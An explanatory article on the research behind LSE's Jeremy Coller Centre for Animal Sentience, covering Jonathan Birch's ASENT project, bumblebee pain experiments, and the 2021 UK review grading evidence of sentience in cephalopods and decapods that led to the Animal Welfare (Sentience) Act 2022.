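# The Foundations of Animal Sentience Project and the 2021 UK Sentience Review: Precursors of the Jeremy Coller Centre at LSE

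## What sentience means, and where UK law stood before 2021

The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience is a research centre at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) that studies the feelings of animals and what they imply for law, policy and animal care. LSE (2025) announced it on 25 March 2025, with a multi-year commitment of £4 million from the Jeremy Coller Foundation, and named the philosopher Jonathan Birch as its first director. The launch event on 30 September included a panel discussion, available through LSE's *Video and Podcast* (2025). The Centre also plans to help campaigning organisations design better interventions and to work towards a code of practice on animals for the AI industry. According to LSE's *The Jeremy Coller Foundation*, the funder wants to support a move away from intensive animal farming, and its other ventures include an investor network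 on the risks of that industry and a $10 million prize for breakthroughs in communication between species.

Public money paid for the work that preceded the Centre. The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, financed the Foundations of Animal Sentience project (ASENT), which Birch led at LSE. Defra, the UK government's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, then commissioned and paid for the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) by Birch, Burn and colleagues. LSE says the findings persuaded ministers to widen a government bill, which Parliament passed as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 (the Sentience Act). The Foundation's gift for the Centre came three years later.

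The review covered two groups of invertebrates, animals without a backbone. Cephalopods are a class of about 750 mollusc species, including octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses. Decapods are an order of about 15,000 crustacean species, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish, shrimps and prawns.

### Sentience, nociception and pain

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger or comfort. A sentient animal need not reflect on its feelings or understand anyone else's. In 2018 the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the government, defined sentience more narrowly as the capacity to experience pain, distress or harm. That definition covers what worries people most, but it leaves out warmth, joy and comfort. Birch and colleagues kept the broad definition but concentrated on negative feelings, because those matter most to animal welfare law. The two definitions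 would classify an animal differently only if it could feel pleasure but never pain or distress.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without any feeling. Specialised receptors called nociceptors respond to extreme heat, strong acid, toxins or a break in the skin. In humans, their signals often lead to pain. When a person touches a hot stove, nociceptors in the fingers trigger a reflex that pulls the hand back. The brain also processes the signals, but the person feels pain only after the hand has begun to move, so the pain cannot have caused the reflex. An animal that jerks away from a hot surface has shown that it detects heat and has a reflex. It may also be in pain, but the jerk is not convincing evidence of that.

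Pain has a sensory side, the perception of an injury or a threatened injury, and an affective side, the unpleasantness that makes a person want the pain to stop. Doctors try to control the affective side with painkillers such as morphine, and most of the ethical concern is about this side. Other states also feel bad and drive an animal to remove their causes, including fear, thirst, cold and boredom. Birch and colleagues treat all of these as relevant to welfare, so the question about a crab covers these other states as well as any pain it feels when someone pulls off a claw.

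### The problem of evidence

No one can observe another's feelings directly, and other mammals cannot report theirs as people can, so scientists argue from their resemblance to humans. The part of the human brain most closely linked to experience is the neocortex, a sheet of nerve tissue two to four millimetres thick with six layers. Other mammals also have a six-layered neocortex, and almost all scientists agree that they are sentient. In birds, a structure called the dorsal pallium has six clusters instead of layers, but its pattern of connections is similar, and there is wide agreement that birds are sentient too.

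The argument is weaker for fish, which have no neocortex and nothing that closely resembles one. Some scientists doubt that fish feel anything, though others strongly disagree. The argument has almost no force for invertebrates, which are separated from humans by more than 500 million years of evolution and whose brains lack even the basic vertebrate plan of forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain.

Resemblance to the human brain can count in favour of sentience, but a lack of resemblance leaves the question open. Birch and colleagues draw a comparison with the cephalopod eye, which is organised very differently from a mammal's, though nobody concludes that cephalopods are blind. The comparison is fair in that different structures can do the same job. But anyone can check whether a cuttlefish sees by watching it hunt, and there is no agreed check like that for feeling.

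That leaves behaviour and cognition, considered alongside the anatomy of the nervous system. The 2021 review looked for eight kinds of evidence along these lines. Birch and colleagues concede that an animal might meet every test and still feel nothing, but they argue that certainty is too much to demand when the risk to welfare is severe. They also say that no one should simply assume an animal is sentient if researchers have investigated it repeatedly and meticulously and found little or no convincing evidence. How much doubt to tolerate is partly a moral question that experiments can't settle, and UK ministers had already had to answer it once, about one species of octopus.

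### Which animals the law protected

Animal experiments in the UK come under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, which at first protected only living vertebrates but let ministers add other animals. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, Home Office minister Charles Wardle reported in December 1992 that the Animal Procedures Committee, which advised the government on the Act, had found no definite scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain or suffering. But a majority of the committee thought there was enough doubt about the common octopus (*Octopus vulgaris*) to give it the benefit of that doubt. The government agreed, and the octopus came under the Act on 1 October 1993 (Hansard, 1994). The Act protected an octopus from the stage when it could feed independently (Hansard, 1995).

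*Octopus vulgaris and Coturnix coturnix* (1994), a note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, put the case more strongly. It attributed the change to the view that cephalopods are highly intelligent, have large and well-developed nervous systems and were "probably capable of suffering emotional distress". Those reasons apply to cephalopods in general, but the order covered only one species, whereas vertebrates had never had to qualify one species at a time. In March 1994 the MP John McAllion asked the government to rule out painful experiments on every other kind of octopus. Wardle refused because the committee's majority thought only *Octopus vulgaris* might meet the test of sentience (Hansard, 1994). He named no biological difference between the common octopus and its relatives that would justify the distinction.

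Protection for the other cephalopods came through EU law. In 2005 a scientific panel of the European Food Safety Authority, an EU advisory body, concluded that cephalopods and decapods belonged in the same category as the animals that EU law on experiments already protected. As the Scottish Government recounts, the EU's 2010 directive on laboratory animals then included cephalopods, on the stated ground that there was scientific evidence of their ability to suffer. Decapods were left out, despite the panel's conclusion. The UK followed with *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*, which extended protection to "any living cephalopod" except embryos.

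Outside the laboratory, the main law in England and Wales was the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence to neglect a protected animal or cause it unnecessary suffering. Protected animals are broadly those under human control, including pets, farm animals and captive wild animals. Section 1 defines "animal" as a vertebrate other than man. Officials wrote in the explanatory notes that the Act was limited to vertebrates because they were "currently the only demonstrably sentient animals".

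The word "currently" allowed for change, and so did the Act. In England and Wales, ministers can add invertebrates of any description by regulations, without a new Act of Parliament, but only if they are satisfied, on the basis of scientific evidence, that the animals are capable of experiencing pain or suffering. They are not required to use this power, even when the evidence is good, and Section 1 does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The *Animal Health and Welfare (Scotland) Act 2006* is also restricted to vertebrates and includes a similar power to extend it.

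Even if crabs were added to the Act, it would still not cover everything people do to them. A-LAW's *Brexit, Article 13, and the debate on recognising "animal sentience" in law* (2017), a briefing from a group of animal welfare lawyers, notes that the Act excludes lawful experiments and anything done in the normal course of fishing.

A few narrower rules did cover invertebrates. Birch and colleagues cite a 2006 order for England that forbids causing them injury or unnecessary suffering in transport, and 2015 regulations that require humane killing even for animals with no other protection. Both are hard to apply while it is uncertain which invertebrates can suffer and which killing methods cause suffering.

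The 1986 Act protected an octopus in a laboratory, but the Animal Welfare Act did not protect the same octopus in a restaurant tank. Neither Act protected crabs. The 2006 notes appeared thirteen years after the government had given the common octopus the benefit of the doubt. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since "demonstrably" sets a higher standard than the benefit of the doubt. But together they meant that protecting an octopus required stronger evidence outside the laboratory than inside it.

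### Article 13 and the gap left by Brexit

EU law classes farm animals as goods, so the rules on free trade between member states apply to them, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a member state cannot ban the live export of animals for food. Welfare organisations wanted the EU treaties to recognise that animals are more than goods, and the UK was among the governments that lobbied for this. The wording began as a non-binding declaration attached to the Maastricht Treaty. It became a protocol in 1999 and, in 2009, Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. Article 13 obliges the EU and its members, "since animals are sentient beings", to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" in their policies on farming, fisheries, transport, research and a few other areas. They must also respect national laws and customs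 on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

Unlike the Animal Welfare Act, which restricts what individuals may do to certain animals, Article 13 requires governments to consider animal welfare when they make policy, and it has no list of species. A-LAW found no equivalent duty in UK legislation, so the duty would lapse when the UK left the EU.

Animals would lose less than the public argument suggested, by A-LAW's own account. The courts had never given "full regard" a clear meaning, and nobody had successfully challenged an EU law for giving too little regard to welfare. EU law still allowed the force-feeding of geese for foie gras, which the UK did not. A-LAW nevertheless saw some value in the article, because public bodies had to be able to show that they had considered welfare, and the Court of Justice had used it to interpret other legislation.

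On 15 November 2017, MPs voted by 313 to 295 against an amendment by the Green MP Caroline Lucas to carry Article 13 into domestic law. Many newspapers and social media users wrongly took the result as a denial that animals feel pain. Ministers had argued that the Animal Welfare Act already recognised sentience. It did so by implication, but it places no duty on ministers when they make policy. A stronger objection was that Article 13 concerns EU policies, and A-LAW agreed that a copy of it might have no practical effect in a country that no longer had EU policies to carry out. On 23 November Michael Gove, the minister in charge of Defra, called the amendment faulty and promised to find another way to recognise sentience in law.

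His answer, Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentencing and Recognition of Sentience) Draft Bill* (2017), came out on 12 December. Most of its text was about raising the maximum prison sentence for animal cruelty from six months to five years. Clause 1 required UK ministers to "have regard to the welfare needs of animals as sentient beings", and to the public interest, when making and carrying out policy. This went further than Article 13 because it applied to every area of policy outside the control of the devolved governments, but it also weakened the duty from "full regard" to "regard".

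The draft defined neither "sentience" nor "animal". Defra suggested that both words could have their ordinary meanings and quoted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines "sentient" as "able to perceive or feel things". Because of the "or", a creature that detects heat but feels nothing could count as sentient, so nociception alone could meet the definition. The dictionary's definition of an animal, an organism with "life, sensation and voluntary motion", did not help with crabs either, because whether they have sensation in the relevant sense was the question in dispute.

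Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee criticised the draft bill. On 1 February 2018, as FarmingUK's *Government has 'failed' on draft Animal Welfare Bill, EFRA says* reported, it called for a separate bill on sentience in which the government could better define the "problematic concepts". No such law was in place when the Brexit transition period ended and Article 13 ceased to bind the UK. Lord Randall of Uxbridge, a Conservative peer, later said in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* that from January 2021, for the first time in more than two decades, nothing required policymakers to consider the interests of animals. This somewhat overstates the loss, since the old duty had applied only where the UK was acting within EU law and had never covered the ban on foxhunting, for example. The government still had to deliver the law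 it had promised and decide which animals it would cover.

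## The Foundations of Animal Sentience project

On 4 September 2019 LSE announced that the European Research Council had awarded Birch a Starting Grant of €1.5 million. These grants support early-career researchers for five years. Royal Holloway, a partner university, lists the project as running from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2024 in its record *Foundations of Animal Sentience*.

LSE's *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)* lists a team of philosophers and biologists. The postdoctoral researchers included Heather Browning, a philosopher who had worked as a zookeeper, and Andrew Crump, a biologist who looked for signs of sentience in bees. Alexandra Schnell, who studies cephalopods and crows at Cambridge, was a collaborator. All three wrote the 2021 review with Birch and Burn. Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London ran the best-known bee experiments, and Matilda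 Gibbons, a PhD student, did many of them. Elli Leadbeater, who studies social bees, was the co-investigator at Royal Holloway, which received £14,258 of the funding.

*A framework for animal sentience*, a retrospective article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, says the project aimed to develop theory, run experiments and have some practical effect. The original plan, reproduced in CORDIS's *The inner lives of animals*, was more academic and did not mention legislation. Its goals were an account of the capacities involved in sentience, a framework for how sentience varies, a set of experimental tests with bees as the test case, and an assessment of what matters most for welfare and ethical status.

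### Five dimensions instead of one scale

People often talk as if some animals were more conscious than others, with humans at the top, then perhaps apes, crows, fish and bees. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argued that no such ranking exists. By a conscious state they mean one that feels like something to the animal, which includes seeing a colour as well as being in pain. They proposed five dimensions along which such states vary:

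- Perceptual richness is the level of detail with which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings. It can differ from one sense to another, so no species has a single overall score.
- Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's experiences vary in feeling good or bad. Rats, for instance, will put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh the two on a common scale.
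- Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. Birds lack the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, and most pigeons can't transfer what they learn in certain parts of one eye's view to the other eye.
- Temporality is how far experiences join up over time, from seeing smooth motion to recalling the past and planning ahead. California scrub-jays plan where to store food.
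- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world outside. A simple form is telling one's own movements apart from outside events, and a more demanding one is recognising one's own body in a mirror.

A single scale fails even within the first dimension. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences, so neither species ranks higher overall. The scores could be averaged, but the result would depend on how much weight smell and sight each received, and no experiment can determine those weights.

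The framework is more useful for organising questions than for answering them. Birch and colleagues drew profiles for elephants, cephalopods and the crow family but called them conjectures, and they had no numerical measure of all five dimensions. Five years later, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) examined all five for the crow family and still could not assign precise values. The number of dimensions isn't settled either. Dung and Newen, whose work *All animals are conscious in their own way* summarises, use ten, and they separate how animals' experiences differ from which animals have experiences at all. The corvid study assumed that the birds are conscious, but whether bees or crabs are conscious is still disputed.

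### The theory-light strategy

Birch (2020) took up that question in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, using bees as his main example. He first discussed two approaches that he thinks fail.

One approach is to apply a theory of human consciousness to animals. According to global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems for planning, reasoning, speech and other tasks. The evidence for this theory comes mostly from people who can report what they experienced. No other animal has the complete human network, and the theory doesn't specify how much of it an animal could lack and still be conscious. Less demanding theories apply to more species but have weaker support, such as carers' accounts of children born with severe damage to the cortex.

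The other approach is to argue from behaviour, without a theory of consciousness. If pain makes humans avoid something, the argument goes, it probably makes animals avoid it too. But a rat's spinal cord can learn avoidance after researchers have disconnected it from the brain, and a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn it too. Anyone who thinks these cases don't show pain needs a theory of what consciousness requires.

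Birch's "theory-light" strategy relies on a single assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that a cluster of an animal's mental abilities works better on things it perceives consciously than on things it perceives unconsciously. Supporters of rival theories of consciousness can accept this hypothesis because it doesn't specify how conscious perception improves those abilities. Only someone who thinks conscious perception has no effect on thinking, or helps only with verbal report, has to reject it.

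The next step is to identify the cluster in humans, and Birch offers three candidates. The first is trace conditioning, in which a person hears a tone and about a second later feels a puff of air in the eye. Clark and Squire found that people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of the tone, the puff and the gap between them. The second is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrows before a target appeared on one side of a screen, then reversed the relation between arrow and target. People who were conscious of the arrows adapted within 100 trials, but those who perceived them unconsciously did not. The third is learning across the senses, such as linking a smell to a shape. The evidence for this one is disputed, because a 2018 experiment seemed to show people linking sights and sounds that they had perceived only unconsciously.

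Researchers would then look for the same abilities in bees. Even if they found all three, a critic could reply that bees have these abilities without any conscious experience. Birch therefore proposes a further test using masking, his shorthand for procedures that can keep a stimulus out of conscious perception while the brain still processes it. A common method is to flash a second image straight after the first. In humans, masking seems to switch off trace conditioning but leave simpler conditioning intact. If one masking procedure switched off all three abilities in bees but left their simpler learning intact, the bees would match the human pattern, and conscious perception would be a good explanation of the match.

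The main objection is that bees can't report what they perceive, so nobody could know that the masking had worked. Birch replies that the pattern would jointly support the conclusions that the procedure had blocked conscious perception and that the abilities depend on it. This is a reasonable answer, but researchers would first have to rule out a more mundane explanation. A mask might simply weaken the signal, and a weak signal could prevent harder kinds of learning before easier ones, even in an animal that feels nothing. The hypothesis does require researchers to hold a task's difficulty constant, but that would be hard with bees.

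Birch also considers a critic who denies that thinking and behaviour could ever be evidence of consciousness. Birch says this critic is also objecting to the scientific study of consciousness in humans. His reply probably doesn't apply to every sceptic, since researchers studying humans can check their results against what people report.

When Birch wrote, no one had tested whether masking affects these abilities in bees, and the evidence for the abilities themselves was mixed. Bees learn reversals in well under 100 trials. Honeybees can link an odour to sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learn the length of the gap. Bumblebees that have learned a pattern by scent then prefer the same pattern by sight. Birch thought the case was still far from strong and took neither side in the debate over insect consciousness. Even clear positive results would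 show only that bees have experiences, not that any of them are painful.

### The bumblebee experiments

The two bee experiments that CORDIS highlights dealt with pain more directly, and neither used masking. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) had named two behaviours that would help distinguish pain from nociception. One was trading off harm against other needs, and the other was prolonged grooming of an injured spot, which nobody had yet reported in bees.

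In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested the trade-off on 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee entered an arena alone and chose among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Coloured squares distinguished the two pairs. All the feeders were at room temperature in the first stage. In the second, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held the 40% solution to 55 °C.

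When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them cut their share of feeding visits from 0.5 to 0.3. The bees avoided the heated feeders less when the unheated ones held weaker sugar. The central result is that the sugar concentration in the other feeders affected the bees' choices more when the 40% feeders were hot, but the statistical evidence for this is modest (P = 0.039, 32 bees). Landings without feeding also fell, from an average of 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees had learned to choose by colour or position and that the decision therefore took place in the brain.

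That rules out a simple reflex, but it doesn't require feeling. A brain could weigh the value of sugar against the harm of heat and act on the result without experiencing either. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) had already explained earlier bumblebee results by motivation alone. Gibbons and colleagues also cite a trade-off in a nematode worm, although the worm was responding to things it sensed directly, while the bees were using memory. They call their result consistent with pain but "not a formal proof".

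In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues used 82 bees from seven colonies to test whether bees groom an antenna after it is exposed to noxious heat. They touched one antenna of 30 bees for five seconds with a soldering iron at 65 °C and did the same to 28 others with an unheated iron. The remaining 24 were handled but not touched with the iron. Four people who didn't know which treatment each bee had received then timed the grooming in 25-minute videos.

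Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna far more than the other one, but it made no difference whether the iron had been hot. Heat had an effect only in the first two minutes, when bees touched with the hot iron groomed the touched antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other for 0.75. For bees touched with the cold iron, the averages were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers examined nine time windows, and only this one had a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests. Other invertebrates also groom in the first few minutes after an injury, which makes the timing plausible, but a repeat experiment that specified the two-minute window in advance would be more convincing.

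A reflex is again the obvious alternative explanation. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spines moved their legs roughly towards the place where something had hurt them. Gibbons and colleagues reply that those movements were less precise than the bees' grooming, and that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain. But a brain can also produce grooming automatically. In fruit flies, researchers have found neurons that trigger antennal grooming when stimulated, and Gibbons and colleagues suggest that bees may use similar circuits.

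With the grooming, Gibbons and colleagues count five of the 2021 review's eight kinds of evidence for bees and their relatives, enough for a rating of "strong evidence". The grooming also refutes the old claim that insects never protect an injured part of the body. "Obviously this is not proof of pain," Birch told CORDIS, though he thought it should change how people treat insects. The CORDIS article, however, describes the trade-off as a decision about how much pain to withstand, which assumes that the insects feel pain.

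### A framework for acting under uncertainty

Even if experiments can't settle the matter, people must still decide how to treat the animals. Birch had addressed this problem before the grant, in a 2017 paper where he proposed a precautionary principle for animal sentience. Under this principle, one credible sign of sentience in an order of animals would be enough to bring that order under legal protection. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, objected that evidence meeting such a low bar would not justify action. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, conceded that a single sign may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection.

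That concession became a category of its own nearly three years after the 2021 review, in *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024), the book Birch regards as the project's most central output. In the book, an animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An animal that falls short is an "investigation priority" if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

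Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are sentience candidates, and so are adult insects and the large group of decapods that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish. Another group of decapods, which includes many farmed prawns, is an investigation priority, along with spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematodes. Bees qualify as candidates, even though Birch had found the case for their consciousness incomplete in 2020, because candidates need only a realistic possibility of sentience, which is a much lower standard than a strong case.

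If an animal is a sentience candidate, people who put it at risk of suffering are negligent if they don't consider what precautions would be proportionate, though candidacy doesn't entitle it to any particular protection. Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that erring on the side of caution is "a very vague slogan" that could cover anything from a tiny gesture to a dramatic change in how people live. So he proposes four tests for a measure: it should be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with other decisions. By these tests, he thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming, and to ban boiling candidates alive without stunning them first. He suggests licensing insect farms on condition that they follow a code of good practice.

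He offers these as proposals for citizens' panels to debate. Scientists can estimate how likely a lobster is to suffer, but how much people should give up to reduce that risk is a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. Birch expects reasonable people to disagree and wants an informed, inclusive process that still reaches a decision and revisits it when the evidence changes. Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, fears that the search for agreement will produce only minimal protection. A ban on octopus farming would go further than that, but a panel might not support it. Adenitire would rather base protection on animal rights, but concedes that governments are less likely to adopt them.

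The book also applies the framework to AI and argues that regulation should go further than the risks from current systems alone would justify. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) shares Birch's doubts about today's systems but rejects his reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously, partly because they depend on the assumption that the right kind of computation could be enough for a mind.

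West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, accepts the democratic principle behind the panels but argues that Birch doesn't live up to it. Before a panel meets, scientists have to agree on which possibilities are realistic enough to take seriously, even if they disagree about which is true. West thinks this forces them to make consequential moral judgments without answering to the public. Birch's definition gives West some support, since whether a possibility would be "irresponsible to ignore" is partly a moral question. If scientists leave an animal off the list, a panel may never discuss it.

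One of Birch's own examples supports this point. In 1994 an expert taskforce confidently declared that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain, and Birch suspects that fear of the consequences influenced its statement. West proposes formal expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert opinions. It wouldn't remove the value judgments, but it would let the public see and challenge them. West's article is one of 21 commentaries on Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) in the journal *Animal Sentience*, which had listed no reply from Birch by 1 December 2026.

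## The 2021 review of cephalopods and decapods

Defra commissioned the review through LSE Consulting, the university's consultancy arm, and it came out in November 2021, near the end of ASENT's second year. Charlotte Burn, who studies animal welfare and behaviour at the Royal Veterinary College, joined Birch, Browning, Crump and Schnell as an author. They drew on more than 300 scientific studies, going back to the original experiments instead of relying on earlier reviews, and took evidence from both fishing bodies and animal welfare groups. Two outside experts chosen by Defra reviewed the report.

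Nicola Clayton, a Cambridge psychologist who had written the 2020 paper on dimensions of consciousness with Birch and Schnell, contributed an admiring foreword. She was therefore not an independent judge, but she raised some doubts about how the criteria fit together.

### From seven criteria to eight

In 1991, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up a well-known checklist for animal pain, usually named after Smith and Boyd. The European Food Safety Authority's panel used it to reach its 2005 conclusion on cephalopods and decapods. Three of the checklist's seven criteria concerned anatomy: receptors for harmful stimuli, higher brain centres, and nerves joining the two. The others were opioid receptors in the central nervous system, responses that painkillers alter, responses similar to a human's, and lasting changes in behaviour, such as unwillingness to go through a painful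 procedure again.

Birch and colleagues thought this list was too narrow in some ways and too easy to satisfy in others. It was written with vertebrates in mind, and an invertebrate might regulate pain with chemicals other than opioids. But a simple reflex could count as a response similar to a human's, and lasting changes in behaviour could come from sensitisation, in which an animal reacts more strongly to a stimulus after earlier exposure to it. Sea anemones show sensitisation even though they have no central nervous system.

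The new list has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. The animal's own brain chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, anaesthetics and anti-anxiety drugs, change its response to harm or threat in a way that fits with a change in pain or distress.
5. It trades off harm or threat against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a common scale.
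6. It protects the injured part of its body, for example by grooming or guarding it, in a way that goes beyond a reflex.
7. It learns to link something harmful with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Sensitisation doesn't count, and neither does merely getting used to a stimulus.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to prefer a place where it can get one.

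*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), a journal version of the framework and the decapod evidence, explains the choice of behaviours. Feelings plausibly help an animal combine information, compare its needs and deal with the most urgent one, so the behavioural criteria test for abilities of that kind. As a check on the list, the review notes that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. The list therefore gives sensible results at the extremes, but the disputed animals lie between them.

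### Grading the evidence

Birch and colleagues gave a confidence level for each criterion in each group of animals. Very high confidence meant that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. High confidence meant that they were convinced, although some reasonable doubt remained. They used medium confidence where they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence, and low confidence where there was little evidence either way.

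The overall grade depends on how many criteria a group meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With none or one, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown that the animals fail the other criteria. Applying this rule to the review's summary table gives the following results:

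| Group | Criteria met | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | Substantial |
| Crayfish and clawed lobsters | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
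| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, including king prawns | 1 | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |

The review is inconsistent about caridean shrimps. Clayton's foreword and the final chapter both call the evidence for them substantial, a grade that requires meeting three criteria, but in the table they meet only two. They have medium confidence on two others, which doesn't count under the rule. The final chapter also describes the evidence for them as equal to that for spiny lobsters, which fits the lower grade. In their 2022 article, Crump and colleagues named only the hermit crab group and the crayfish and clawed lobsters as having substantial evidence.

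A low count doesn't mean that sentience is improbable. No group clearly failed any criterion, and confidence was low only because good evidence was lacking. The grades therefore partly reflect how much scientists have studied each group.

### Three experiments

The most persuasive result in the review comes from an experiment that Robyn Crook published in 2021. Crook put Bock's pygmy octopuses in a three-chambered apparatus and noted which chamber each animal preferred. She then injected eight octopuses in one arm with dilute acetic acid and seven controls with saline, and confined each animal in the chamber it had preferred. The octopuses given acid later avoided that chamber, but the controls did not. When Crook gave injured octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where it had taken effect. Uninjured octopuses given lidocaine did not develop this preference,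 so the drug was not attractive in itself.

The injured octopuses also groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped away some of the skin. Crook recorded prolonged activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain. Lidocaine stopped both the grooming and the nerve activity.

The fact that the grooming stopped is weaker evidence of pain than the choice of chamber. Crump and colleagues point out that a drug acting outside the brain may just make nociceptors less responsive, so a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily show that the animal was in pain. But to choose a chamber later, an octopus had to learn where it had got relief. This was one study, though, with seven or eight animals in each group.

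Without Crook's study, octopuses would meet five criteria instead of seven, and their evidence would fall from very strong to strong, level with true crabs. The study is the only evidence that octopuses meet criterion 8. For criterion 4, earlier work had shown that lidocaine silences cephalopod nerves, but only Crook linked this to behaviour after an injury. Other experiments support the remaining five criteria. Under the review's rule, the law should still treat animals for which the evidence is strong as sentient, so the case for protecting octopuses would remain.

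Appel and Elwood (2009) looked for a trade-off in hermit crabs, which live in other animals' empty shells and prefer some kinds to others. They gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and compared the voltages at which the crabs moved out. Crabs in a preferred type of shell left at an average of 17.7 volts, and crabs in a less desirable type at 15.0 volts. This suggests that the crabs put up with more pain to keep a better home, but Birch and colleagues had several doubts.

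Appel and Elwood used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.0465, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The more common two-tailed test would have given 0.093, which researchers would not normally call significant. In a separate experiment at a constant 8 volts, 8 of 22 crabs left the poorer shells and 4 of 33 left the better ones, which was also a borderline result (p = 0.047). The two kinds of shell also differed in shape, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crabs in the poorer shells and given them a stronger shock.

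Magee and Elwood later avoided the problem of shape by varying the smell of the water. Crabs were more likely to stay in their shells when they could smell a predator, which would fit with weighing the shock against the danger outside. But a strong smell of mussels, a possible food, had the same effect, which is hard to explain as a response to danger. The review therefore gives hermit crabs only medium confidence on trade-offs, and this well-known experiment does not raise their grade. The third criterion they meet is self-protection. In another shock experiment, 31 of the 61 crabs that left their shells groomed their abdomens.

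The third experiment, by Fossat and colleagues (2014), was much larger, testing 267 crayfish in a cross-shaped maze with two light arms and two dark ones. Crayfish that had been stressed with electric fields were much less willing to enter the light arms. Their brains also contained more serotonin, a chemical involved in human anxiety, and injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish made them avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, made stressed crayfish willing to explore the light arms again. The same laboratory found similar results in 130 more crayfish, and in crayfish that other animals had attacked.

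This is good evidence that crayfish and humans share some of the chemistry of anxiety. Fossat and colleagues were right to call the behaviour only "anxiety-like", because the drug could act on the same chemistry in an animal that feels nothing. The review also does not count the result as a trade-off, since stress might simply make crayfish more sensitive to threats. Similarly, a nematode worm tolerates more danger when hungry because hunger dampens its detection of threats.

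The very high confidence on criterion 4 for crayfish and clawed lobsters comes from this one laboratory's work on one species of crayfish. Without that work, the group would meet two criteria and have only "some evidence". The experiments included no lobsters, which have the higher grade because they are in the same group as crayfish.

### Protecting every species

Birch and colleagues took this kind of generalisation further by recommending that UK animal welfare law treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient, including penaeid shrimps and nautiluses, which meet one criterion each. Researchers have tested few decapod species in relevant experiments, and they often choose animals that live nearby or are easy to keep. The evidence on mammals is uneven too, since much of it comes from laboratory rats, yet nobody proposes to leave out untested mammals.

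They also had a practical reason. Few people know how biologists divide up the decapods, so a law that covered true crabs but not lobsters would be confusing. Swiss law uses a broader category, decapods that mainly walk rather than swim, and the review mentions it as an alternative. But that category would leave out caridean shrimps, for which the evidence is as good as for spiny lobsters.

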